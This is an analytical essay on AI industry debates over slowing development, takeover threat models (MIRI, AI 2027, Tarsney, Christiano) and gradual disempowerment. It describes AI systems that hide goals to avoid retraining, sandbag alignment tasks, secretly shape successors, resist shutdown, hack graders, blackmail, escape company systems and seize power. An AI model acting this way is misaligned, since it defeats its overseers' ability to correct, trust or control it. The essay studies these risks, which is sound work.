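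Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the developer xAI, predicted in September 2025 that by the 2030s AI would "probably" be smarter than all humans, according to the newsletter Axios AI+. He told the British prime minister in 2023 that AI would bring a "universal high income". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), the Associated Press's survey of the leaders' positions, quotes his proposal this summer that rival developers get a week or two to examine each new model, since they understand the technology better than officials do and have an incentive to find faults.

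Meta's Mark Zuckerberg worries about too much control. In July, Semafor reports, he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", and said he was surprised at how much talk of doom there was. A year earlier, according to Fortune (2025), he was committed to building "full general intelligence" for Meta's products.

| Leader | Expected date | Expected benefit | Stated danger | Policy asked for |
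|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Powerful AI within a year or two of June 2026, if scaling laws hold | Cures for most major diseases in 5–10 years, faster growth | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption | Mandatory tests, evaluators inside companies, speed limits; no pause |
| Altman | AI doing a significant share of OpenAI's research by March 2028 | Abundant intelligence and energy, a personal AGI for everyone | Loss of control, concentrated power | Shared safety standards, limits on how far AI may outstrip people |
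| Hassabis | AGI within "a few short years" of July 2026 | Perhaps an end to disease | Risks to national security, among others | An American-led standards body |
| Musk | AI probably smarter than all humans by the 2030s | A universal high income | Agrees with Amodei's warning | Rivals test each other's models |
| Zuckerberg | None given | General intelligence in everyday products | A few institutions controlling superintelligence | Each company sets its own pace |

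The dates in the table are for different milestones. AI could be doing a large part of OpenAI's research in March 2028 without being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. So Amodei and Altman could both be right, or one could be wrong by years, even if they broadly agree on how fast AI is improving.

The leaders disagree more about who should have powerful AI. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), they dispute whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Zuckerberg wants to spread it, and Altman wants to do so once it is safe enough. Amodei would contain it more tightly, with democracies sharing advanced chips among themselves and denying them to adversaries.

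### Nine hours in September

By the summer, many people building these systems wanted a slowdown to be possible. In July, 1,224 AI workers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition whose title Amodei later borrowed. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). Early in September, an Anthropic employee resigned and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives", according to Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026).

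Amodei published his essay a few days later, at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, September 12. Berkowitz (2026), in the Axios report *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes how the leaders of three rival developers also endorsed slower progress that day. About an hour after the essay appeared, Musk quoted it on X and added, "Dario is right." He had backed a slowdown before, in March 2023, when he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At 12:30 p.m., Altman wrote that he agreed on the need "to pace the frontier". In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m., Hassabis called the direction correct but said that "the details need working through".

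They had endorsed it to rather different degrees. Musk's three words committed him to nothing specific, and Hassabis left the details open. Huamani reports that OpenAI went further and joined Anthropic in promising to admit outside evaluators. But neither "slower" nor "pacing" came with a number, so an outsider could not have said what would count as breaking the promise.

Musk's position is especially hard to pin down. Duprey (2026) reports in *Gang of 3* that Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, separately phoned the White House in the same week to oppose a new federal oversight body, and that the proposal then disappeared. The source is an investment site, so the story deserves some caution, but it would fit what Musk has said. He can favor slower progress without trusting officials to supervise it.

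Not everyone in the industry agreed. Zuckerberg wrote that every lab already had "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace, and pointed to the liability that companies face if their models do harm. He accepted that a company might pause for safety reasons but opposed a joint pause, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips and might lose sales in a slowdown, said that market forces were enough and "we don't need any new laws".

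Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed pacing but said a handful of entities must not control it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, shared the aim of building advanced AI safely, but thought Anthropic was adding to the danger by encouraging people to see its model Claude as humanlike.

Zuckerberg's argument works well for ordinary accidents. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can sue, so the developer has a reason to prevent it. But the argument works badly for the harms Amodei and Pachocki fear most. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so beyond some point a larger disaster costs its owners nothing extra. Courts would also be of little use after a real loss of control. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation.

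David Sacks, a former Trump official, raised a different objection that Saturday night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said he would otherwise regard their appeal as an attempt at regulatory capture. Constantin reports in *Sam Altman* (2026) that within three days Altman said OpenAI would not wait for Congress.

Berkowitz saw no similar change of view in China, and public statements by at least one Chinese executive support that observation. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's annual conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and that the final goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. Amodei wants a speed limit to prevent this kind of self-improvement.

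### Why build something so dangerous?

Anthropic's leaders are trying to build powerful AI even though they believe it might cause a catastrophe. Amodei argues that many organizations can build it, so if the careful ones abstain, either the world loses the benefits or authoritarian governments get the technology first. In his view, the risk also depends on how developers train their models, how well they can see inside them, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. A careful company can therefore do some good by building its own models safely, and more by influencing how everyone else builds theirs.

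He calls the second effect the "Race to the Top". If a researcher with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can exert the same kind of pressure. Published safety methods also spread because rivals can copy them.

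Pachocki gives a related reason for OpenAI's approach, writing that the company sought huge amounts of computing power because it saw no other way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. He adds that much of what researchers know about alignment came out of work on more capable models, including the training method that made early chatbots helpful and the practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He also thinks the world will need powerful, well-behaved AI to defend itself against powerful, badly behaved AI, and he considers this the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

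The September events offer some support for the Race to the Top. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, and OpenAI made the same promise within four days. According to Amodei, the White House later advocated similar steps in an accord on superintelligence. But OpenAI might have admitted evaluators anyway, because its agents had just attacked another company and Congress was under pressure to act.

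### Whether careful builders speed up the race

The difficulty with this argument is that every developer can make it, citing the others as the reason it must build. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy draws its rivals into two races, one toward better safety and one toward superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor trade because even Anthropic's standard of safety is still badly inadequate.

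Amodei largely concedes the mechanism, writing that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Mowshowitz replies that it makes such sacrifices only some of the time.

Both effects could be real, so the net result depends on their relative size. Suppose Anthropic's example makes the industry careful enough to cut the chance of catastrophe by 20%, while the extra competition raises it by 25%. With these invented numbers, the effects cancel out (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and Anthropic's existence leaves the risk unchanged. The true numbers are very hard to estimate because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of them.

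Amodei also notes that a company can still pull others upward from second place, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for first. Amodei's point weakens the case for leading rather than just staying close. Pachocki's point about alignment research still holds, because a company just behind the frontier would still have powerful models to study.

Amodei's remark about bacteria is also part of a reply. If nobody could have done useful alignment work on the models of 2023, then reaching today's models sooner did little harm. That is plausible for laboratory research, but it leaves out the time that governments need. In his June essay, Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, while AI goes from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses". A slower start would have given legislators some more time to act.

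### Slowing down together

Even a company that regrets the race has trouble leaving it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem with a standard example from game theory. Take two companies that can each slow down or race, and score the four results for the first company from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
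|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 3 | 1 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 2 |

A company does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival slows, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by slowing. Promises won't help, because each company gains by breaking its own. The companies need a law with penalties that make racing unprofitable.

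However, the 4 in the table is right only if winning the race is worth having. If the winner would probably lose control of what it built, a leader might rank winning alone below slowing together, which would swap the 3 and the 4. A company would then want to slow down if it were confident that its rival would too, and would race only out of distrust. Inspectors could do much to solve this version of the problem, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

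Amodei's and Pachocki's stated beliefs fit this more hopeful version. But a single important developer with the original ranking could restart the race, and Zuckerberg and Huang do not accept that the industry needs to coordinate at all. So it makes sense for Amodei to ask for legislation as well as inspectors.

American laws would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slow by more, he writes, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious danger to national security. He hopes to gain a year or two. If the American lead is shorter than that, he needs either an agreement with China or tighter chip controls to lengthen the lead. He is pursuing both, although tighter controls may make an agreement harder to reach.

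Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead is in, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees little reason to assume that the United States would still control it. This is a good argument against treating a lead as safety, but a lead may still be useful because the country ahead may be able to decide how much time to spend on precautions.

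Other critics ask why these companies should decide at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race whose speed it wants to help set, and is preparing to sell shares. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for a project to build machines that replace people, and that voters would reject it given the chance.

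Amodei answered a related charge in November by saying that his essays constantly call for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. His proposals are partly consistent with that, since they would give elected governments real power over how quickly companies build powerful AI and which models they may release. But on Lovely's question of whether companies should build it at all, Amodei still answers that if they don't, someone worse will.

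## The view that agents will take control from people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the assumption in Amodei's answer that it matters who builds superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence trained with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, however careful its builders were. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied this risk for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay making the same case, puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

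### Four steps to losing control

The argument does not require anyone to build a hostile machine. It runs as follows:

1. Training rewards whatever scores well, which may not be what the developer meant.
2. Capable agents with many different goals find resources and freedom from interference useful.
3. An agent that expects people to correct it has a reason to appear cooperative.
4. Past some level of capability, correction fails.

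Suppose a developer trains the online shop's agent on practice complaints and gives it a point whenever the customer marks one as resolved. Fixing the tax rule earns the point, but so does giving a refund the shop didn't owe or talking the customer into giving up. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned points, and the developer can't simply look inside the finished model to see which of these it now aims at. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has the same weakness. In *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Geoffrey Hinton warns that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended".

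Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on their genes, and it produced people who like sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed. An agent's goals might likewise match its developer's wishes only under the conditions of training.

In this argument, an agent can have a "goal" without having feelings. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that steers toward winning and changes its plan whenever the opponent blocks it. It captures pieces because doing so helps it win. Money, computing power and more time switched on could similarly help an agent achieve almost any aim in the wider world. A person who wants to shut the agent down or change its goal is then an obstacle.

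If such an agent can tell that its developer will retrain it for showing the wrong goal, it can protect the goal by hiding it. MIRI describes the strategy as "Lay low and act nice until you have an opportunity to seize power", and says that people of quite modest intelligence manage it. An honest agent and a patient, deceptive one would therefore both behave well in a test.

For the last step, Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into "before", when an AI is too weak to resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. Engineers can test their safety ideas only in the first period, but need them to work on the first try in the second. To explain why people would lose, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than anyone alive, which gives them about 200 years of thought each week. MIRI concedes that experiments would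 slow them down, but still expects their technology to overwhelm ours. Extinction could then be a side effect, as factories and power plants used up the land, air and sunlight that people need.

### A vote in October 2027

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of the argument, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini add the premise that people would build and deploy such systems despite the danger. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues tell a story about how that could happen.

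In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its agents mainly for AI research, so that each model helps to build the next. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person and thinks about 50 times faster. Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part rewarded honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable claims, it rewarded answers that merely looked honest just as much as honest ones. Agent-4 ends up driven to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and treats OpenBrain's written rules as a nuisance.

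In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has Agent-4 design its successor, Agent-5, which is supposed to follow OpenBrain's rules. Agent-4 secretly plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4. Two signs point to this plan. Copies of Agent-4 do better at some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs their workings, as if they had been trying to do the tasks badly. Probes of the model's internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception and takeover during unrelated work. Neither sign is proof, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. After a whistleblower goes to *The New York Times*, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

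In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials and persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons. China's AI makes the same case about the US in Beijing. In 2029 the two countries make peace and replace both systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the goals of the AIs that designed it. People have cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills them with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories.

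In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers cut off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate. They then question copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains a weaker model, Safer-1, which reasons in readable English so that people can spot any plotting. The team has an aligned successor by January 2028 and a superintelligence by April. But the government has folded the leading American AI projects into OpenBrain, and a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the merged project. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

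The forecasters wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first and added the other to show a more hopeful course. The mirrored votes do not mean that they think the two endings equally likely. They describe the scenario as an attempt to predict accurately, not a recommendation, and have since revised its dates. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario, contains their recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040.

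Researchers detect the problem in both endings. The race ending goes wrong because ambiguous evidence and a close rival make it easy for the committee to believe the reassuring interpretation. A follow-up, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two more competitors, each a month behind, so it would lose even more by stopping. In the slowdown ending, researchers align a highly capable system in about three months, whereas MIRI thinks the problem could easily take several generations of researchers. Even people who expect a takeover by default disagree enormously about how hard it is to prevent.

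### Whether developers get what they train for

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI start-up Mechanize and so have a stake in AI progress, criticize the comparison with evolution in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They point out that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the standard way to train a model, directly adjusts all the model's internal numbers. They think a person's upbringing is a closer comparison. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

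Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, has suggested selective breeding as another comparison. Unlike evolution, breeders choose the traits they want in each generation. Dogs are an encouraging example, although their breeders started with an animal whose basic nature they already knew.

These objections seriously weaken the claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" however developers train it. An analogy with evolution can't support that much confidence. But the objections show only that training can come close to its target, and a very powerful agent might have to be closer than that. Medieval Europeans also grew up condemning interest, but their bankers found ingenious ways to charge it. Agent-4 treats OpenBrain's rules in much the same way. In a milder example this year, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the grader that scored their work.

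Yudkowsky and Soares also list cases in which models blackmailed, cheated or flattered people, and read them as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all these things too, so the cases fit human drives better. That seems right, but it isn't very reassuring, because a model that blackmails people as a human might would still be dangerous if it had superhuman abilities.

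### What follows from logic alone

The second step looks almost self-evident, since power helps with nearly any goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) works out how much of the step can be proved.

Tarsney imagines an agent facing a tree of choices and chance events, where each path ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes. Every strategy gives the agent a "lottery", meaning a probability for each outcome, and the agent picks the lottery with the highest expected value according to its own preferences. Tarsney draws the agent's goals at random to represent ignorance of them. The draw favors no outcome over another and rules out no set of preferences, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney proves that, under these assumptions, the agent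 is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

Shutdown is a simple case. Suppose that shutting the agent down leads to outcome A. If it stays on, it can still get A by doing nothing, or it can bring about B. Half of all random agents prefer B, so they stay on. The other half prefer A and can get it either way, so they toss a coin. Altogether 75% stay on. If an agent that stays on can choose freely among *n* outcomes, including A, and is never indifferent between two of them, the same reasoning gives:

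P(stays on) = 1 − 1/(2*n*)

With ten outcomes, that is 95%. No agent in this example has an instinct for survival.

Tarsney also proves a stronger result about gains that widen an agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly does. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose such a gain, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

In most real choices, neither option includes all the possibilities of the other. An agent that escapes supervision, for example, gains freedom but loses the trust and better hardware it might have earned by staying supervised. Tarsney shows that no useful definition of power can rank every such pair of options, so an observer often can't predict what the agent will do without knowing its goals. He finds the theory more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. That makes sense,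 because an agent that could bring about almost anything would get close to its preferred outcome, whatever that was. The theory therefore predicts less about today's agents than about far more powerful ones that nobody has built.

An agent that tries to seize power also risks losing what it could get by cooperating. Suppose it gets a fraction *c* of everything it wants by cooperating, all of it if a takeover succeeds, and nothing if a takeover fails. It gains by trying only if the chance of success is greater than *c*. If cooperation gives it 90% of what it wants, that chance must be above 90%. If its developer is about to erase its goals, *c* is close to zero, and even a small chance of success makes trying worthwhile. AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run effects of AI, makes the general point that the takeover argument depends on quantities, such as how far AI goals differ from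 ours and how easily AI systems could cause destruction.

The largest gap is between random goals and trained ones, since developers work hard to make their models' goals non-random. Tarsney acknowledges that the case for catastrophe also requires alignment to be hard, and he is not sure that it is. The second step therefore depends heavily on the first. If training usually instills roughly the right goals, including a reluctance to take power from people, we can infer little about the agents that companies will build from a theorem about random agents.

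### Agents with many motives

Tarsney calls it a substantive assumption that his agents always maximize expected value. Amodei objects to a similar assumption in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that the takeover argument tacitly assumes that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it by whatever means work best. He says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more complicated psychologically, with many humanlike motives and personas picked up from human writing.

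Yudkowsky replies that the number of goals is irrelevant, because a system with a hundred goals would have just as much use for resources as a system with one. He and others used examples with one goal because they are easier to explain.

Yudkowsky is right that an agent with many goals may still seek control, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027* despite its conflicting drives. But Amodei's objection also concerns how an agent pursues its goals. Most people have many goals that power would serve, but few plot to seize a government, because other motives get in the way, such as honesty, affection, laziness and a dislike of bossing others around. An agent that learned from human writing might have some of these motives as well.

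MIRI's best answer is that solving long, difficult problems is almost the same thing as pursuing a goal relentlessly. A developer who trains agents to finish month-long projects has to reward them for getting around obstacles, which can include the agents' own scruples. Whether such training would wear away an agent's other motives is an empirical question that neither Amodei's findings about existing models nor MIRI's chess program can settle.

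Amodei does not conclude that the danger is small. He thinks a model could come to seek power in messier ways, for instance by imitating the rebellious machines of science fiction or by reasoning its way to an extreme moral view. So he and Yudkowsky agree that a takeover is possible but disagree about whether it is the default outcome.

### One try or many

Barnett and colleagues consider a hidden plot by an AI agent as far-fetched as a coworker's plot to poison the office with homemade cookies. They argue that it could be true, but that nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The comparison is a little unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares. We trust the coworker because we know a lot about people, and because nobody has spent months rewarding her for looking generous. But Barnett and colleagues are right that the possibility of pretense is not evidence of it. To deceive its developer,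 an agent would need a goal that outlasts its current task, an understanding of how the developer might change that goal, and enough self-control to maintain the pretense across millions of conversations.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the sharp line between "before" and "after". Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to be in a similar position for a long time. Developers could use that time to find and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about dragons that will roast their captors once grown, however fast they grow. Barnett and colleagues reasonably object that the story is about creatures that don't exist.

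MIRI has a better answer, which is that no test of an agent that can't take over reveals what it would do if it could. Similarly, giving a candidate power in a board game while they know someone is watching doesn't show whether they would abuse great power.

A gradual rise in capability weakens this answer but does not refute it. If agents differ in patience and judgment, some should try to take control too early, fail, and give people a warning. How much the warning helps depends on the time between the first failed attempt and the first successful one. Ten years would allow many rounds of correction, while a few months might allow one or two, with a rival close behind.

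### Christiano's warning

Christiano thinks an AI takeover could be months away. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he opened a lecture series in Toronto on November 9, 2026 by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that anyone trying to stop them, including the American president, would have no more success than one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require extinction, so his figures are not directly comparable with MIRI's.

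Paul Christiano puts the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published a week later, he puts the risk over the next year at closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed. He also sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they do not slow down.

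Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarizes how Christiano thinks agents could take control. A swarm of agents inside an AI company gains control of the company's systems and copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure, and after that the government. Christiano thinks this could happen soon, mainly because AI is doing more and more of the work of AI research.

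He wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from thieves. "I think they should stop that right now," he says in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Without better security, if a company noticed something wrong and halted, another country might carry on with a stolen copy. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and hopes that AI systems will find a solution as they improve. MIRI considers it unsound to rely on unaligned AI to find one.

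Christiano's judgment deserves more weight than most because he was not a natural pessimist. He had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His advice would also slow down OpenAI, whose nonprofit foundation's board he recently joined, though he gave the interview as a private citizen. But his numbers are personal estimates, not the output of a model that others can check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016 except for the timing, so the new evidence has mostly changed his view of when the danger arrives.

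### What would count against the view

Barnett and colleagues' most serious charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares accept no evidence against their theory. The two do treat misbehavior by current models as support, while calling friendly behavior very weak evidence because developers trained the models to be friendly. Probability theory limits how far anyone can go in this direction. Let *H* be the theory and *M* the observation that models misbehave. Then:

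P(*H*) = P(*M*) × P(*H* given *M*) + P(not *M*) × P(*H* given not *M*)

The probability we now give to the view that agents will take control from people should equal the average of what it would be after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. If seeing misbehavior would raise it, seeing none must lower it. Suppose someone gives the view a 50% chance, and expects to see misbehavior with 90% probability if it is true and 60% if it is false. Seeing misbehavior should raise their confidence to 60%, and seeing none should lower it to 20%.

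Each step of the argument makes some prediction about systems that people can safely study, though MIRI's essay already contains a reason to discount most of the results:

| Step | What would count against it | MIRI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Training misses its target | Agents do the intended task even when cheating would score better and nobody seems to be watching | Good behavior in tests does not reveal an agent's real goals |
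| Many goals lead to power | Agents on long projects keep turning down access and resources that would help them | An agent with no real chance of taking over proves nothing |
| Agents pretend | Tools for reading a model's internals reliably find hidden goals that testers planted, and find none in ordinary models | Better tools would still leave a superintelligence's goals fragile |
| Correction fails | The same safety methods keep working over several much more capable generations | The first system that could win is different from all earlier ones |

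MIRI does name some things that would matter, including a theory that connects an agent's behavior in training to its behavior once it has real power, and a scientific consensus that building superintelligence is safe. It would also be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. So the charge of unfalsifiability is too strong for the whole view, but it largely holds for the central claim about what a superintelligence would do. The opposite claim, that a superintelligence would be safe, is just as hard to test in advance, and being wrong about it would do far more harm.

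Christiano's forecasts are easier to check, though one year without the predicted events won't refute them. If nobody has lost control by November 2027, a reader who was evenly split between his 10% and a sceptic's 1% should still give his figure a 48% chance of being the better one, because the two figures imply probabilities of 90% and 99% for that outcome. The forecast about superintelligence is a better test. If developers don't slow down and superintelligence doesn't appear, a reader who was evenly split between his one in three and a sceptic's 1% should give his figure about a 40% chance of being the better one.

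Failed attempts, or a long absence of attempts, could be more informative. Developers replace their models every few months, so an agent with unwanted goals of its own can't expect to keep them by waiting. For such an agent *c* is low, and it should be willing to gamble at poor odds unless, like Agent-4, it expects its successor to share its goals. If several generations of increasingly capable agents had real opportunities to escape correction and none tried, MIRI would have to explain why they all waited.

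## The views that most people lose power without an AI revolt

People could lose power even if no agent disobeyed them. Researchers describe two ways this might happen. One is gradual disempowerment, in which companies and governments stop needing people and slowly stop serving them, without anyone planning it. The other is a concentration of power, in which a few people use obedient agents to replace those who could once restrain them by refusing to cooperate.

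### Why institutions have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have treated people fairly well partly because they could not run without people. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. But Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

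About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. Culture depends on people too, though least obviously. Customs and beliefs spread through human minds, so a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them. If agents wrote and passed on most of what people read, a ruinous belief could keep spreading.

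Many individually sensible decisions to use agents could remove this dependence. A company that has a person check every purchase may lose to a competitor that lets an agent buy on its own. A student who expects agents to do accounting has less reason to learn it, so fewer people could take the work back later. Earlier machines also replaced workers, but those workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. The argument holds only if agents eventually do nearly all tasks better or more cheaply than people. It is much weaker if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will keep doing the deciding and delivering.

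In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms.

### A state that no longer lives on wages

In an invented example, a country raises 80% of its revenue by taxing people's wages and spending. A month-long general strike could cost the government almost 7% of a year's revenue (0.8 ÷ 12), so ministers have a strong reason to negotiate. Twenty years later, agents do most of the work and taxes on AI companies bring in 90% of revenue, so the same strike would cost the government less than 1% of a year's revenue.

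The government also has less reason to invest in people. Suppose a year of training costs the state $10,000 and used to raise $15,000 in extra tax over the worker's career. If wages have fallen so far that it raises only $1,500, the state will keep paying for the training only if voters or ministers value it for its own sake.

Kulveit and colleagues cite as evidence "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, since it grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, which probably helped. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, police and army, and nobody has yet seen what happens when a state needs people for almost nothing.

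Kulveit and colleagues warn that the natural remedy, taxing the AI companies and paying everyone an income, moves the problem from the economy to the state. In the example, ministers could stop paying people who protest, and the protesters would have little left to withhold in return. The AI companies, by contrast, could threaten to take 90% of the revenue abroad, and could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. People who have lost their economic power would therefore find it harder to defend their political power, and without political power they could not easily win back their economic power.

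The decline is not inevitable, because a government that still answers to voters can use the same connections to restrain companies. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) gives a reason to act early: institutions that stop deliberating lose the staff and skills they would need to start again. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These estimates depend on the simulation's assumptions and deserve little weight as forecasts.

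### Whether people would let it happen

The people in this account hardly fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August, Jedlička (2026) calls this the account's main weakness. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike for rules on AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the textile workers were.

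Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. The European Union has strong protections for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, so agents would spread at different speeds and meet different resistance. He coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of superhuman AI changes society enough to redirect the technology. September's calls for a slowdown look like a small step toward that point.

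But the machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička admits that their direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues had partly anticipated his objection. They expect strikes to lose their force once employers can replace the strikers, and they expect AI-equipped police to stop unrest before it grows. In a February 2025 post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit restated the premise that institutions serve people mostly because people are so useful to them. Jedlička's history fits this premise better than he suggests, because strikers have usually won by withholding work that somebody needed.

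So the timing of a backlash matters a great deal. In the imagined country, a general strike would be a serious threat in the first few years but only a nuisance after twenty. People would have to resist while most of them still had jobs and the harm was still hard to see. Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Jedlička shows whether they would succeed. Jedlička accepts that some paths still end in disempowerment, and says his paper describes a wider range of possible futures and is not a predictive model.

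### Where the money would go

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that the income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. Agents would invest on the owners' behalf. If agents somehow earned wages of their own, governments could tax away more than half. He also finds it hard to see how presidents and heads of AI companies could lose power by accident if they had truthful, superhumanly capable assistants to warn them.

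Davidson concludes that gradual disempowerment leads either to misaligned AI gaining control or to a few people holding nearly all the power. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though developers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either of those. He spent a couple of days on his notes and calls them "very rough".

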